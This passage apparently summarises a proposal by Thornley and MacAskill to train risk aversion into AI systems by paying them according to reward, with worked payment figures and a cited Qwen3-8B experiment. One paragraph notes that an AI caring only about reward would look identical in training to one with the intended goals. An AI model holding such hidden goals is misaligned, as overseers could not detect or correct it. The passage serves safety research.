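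Their proposal doesn't use a separate decision rule. They want to train the caution into the AI itself, and one of their methods, *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, does this during ordinary expected-return training. The developer pays the AI according to its reward, choosing the amounts so that the utility of its wealth rises in a straight line with its return. For an AI that starts with nothing and makes a single choice, the payment for a return G is

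payment = −(1/α) × log(1 − βG)

where β is a scale that the developer chooses, small enough to keep the logarithm defined. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a return of 4 earns about $51, 6 earns $92 and 8 earns $161, while −10 brings a fine of $69. The expected utility is 0.4 for Safe and 0.46 for Risky, so this AI should take Risky. It is risk-neutral about reward even though it is risk-averse about money.

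The AI is cautious in other choices. Suppose one option returns 4 for certain, and another returns 0 or 7.9 with equal probability. The gamble pays $78 on average and the sure option only $51, but the sure option has the higher average return, 4 against 3.95. Expected-return training therefore teaches the AI to choose the sure option, even though it pays less on average. In this scheme, training for average performance supports caution about money rather than weakening it.

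The method has no effect when only two returns are possible, such as pass and fail, because every AI that wants more money would then maximise its chance of the larger payment. Thornley and MacAskill suggest using tasks with graded scores or letting the AI bet on its own success.

Another difficulty is that payment and reward always favour the same policies during this training. An AI that cared only about reward would do just as well as one with the intended utility function, so the developer can't tell from good training results which one it has produced. A better test would be to have the AI choose between gambles with real payments and no reward attached.

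Such tests would have to use small sums, but the caution matters most when the stakes are enormous. Zhang and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to be cautious in low-stakes gambles. According to Thornley and MacAskill, much of this caution carried over to astronomically high stakes, though imperfectly.
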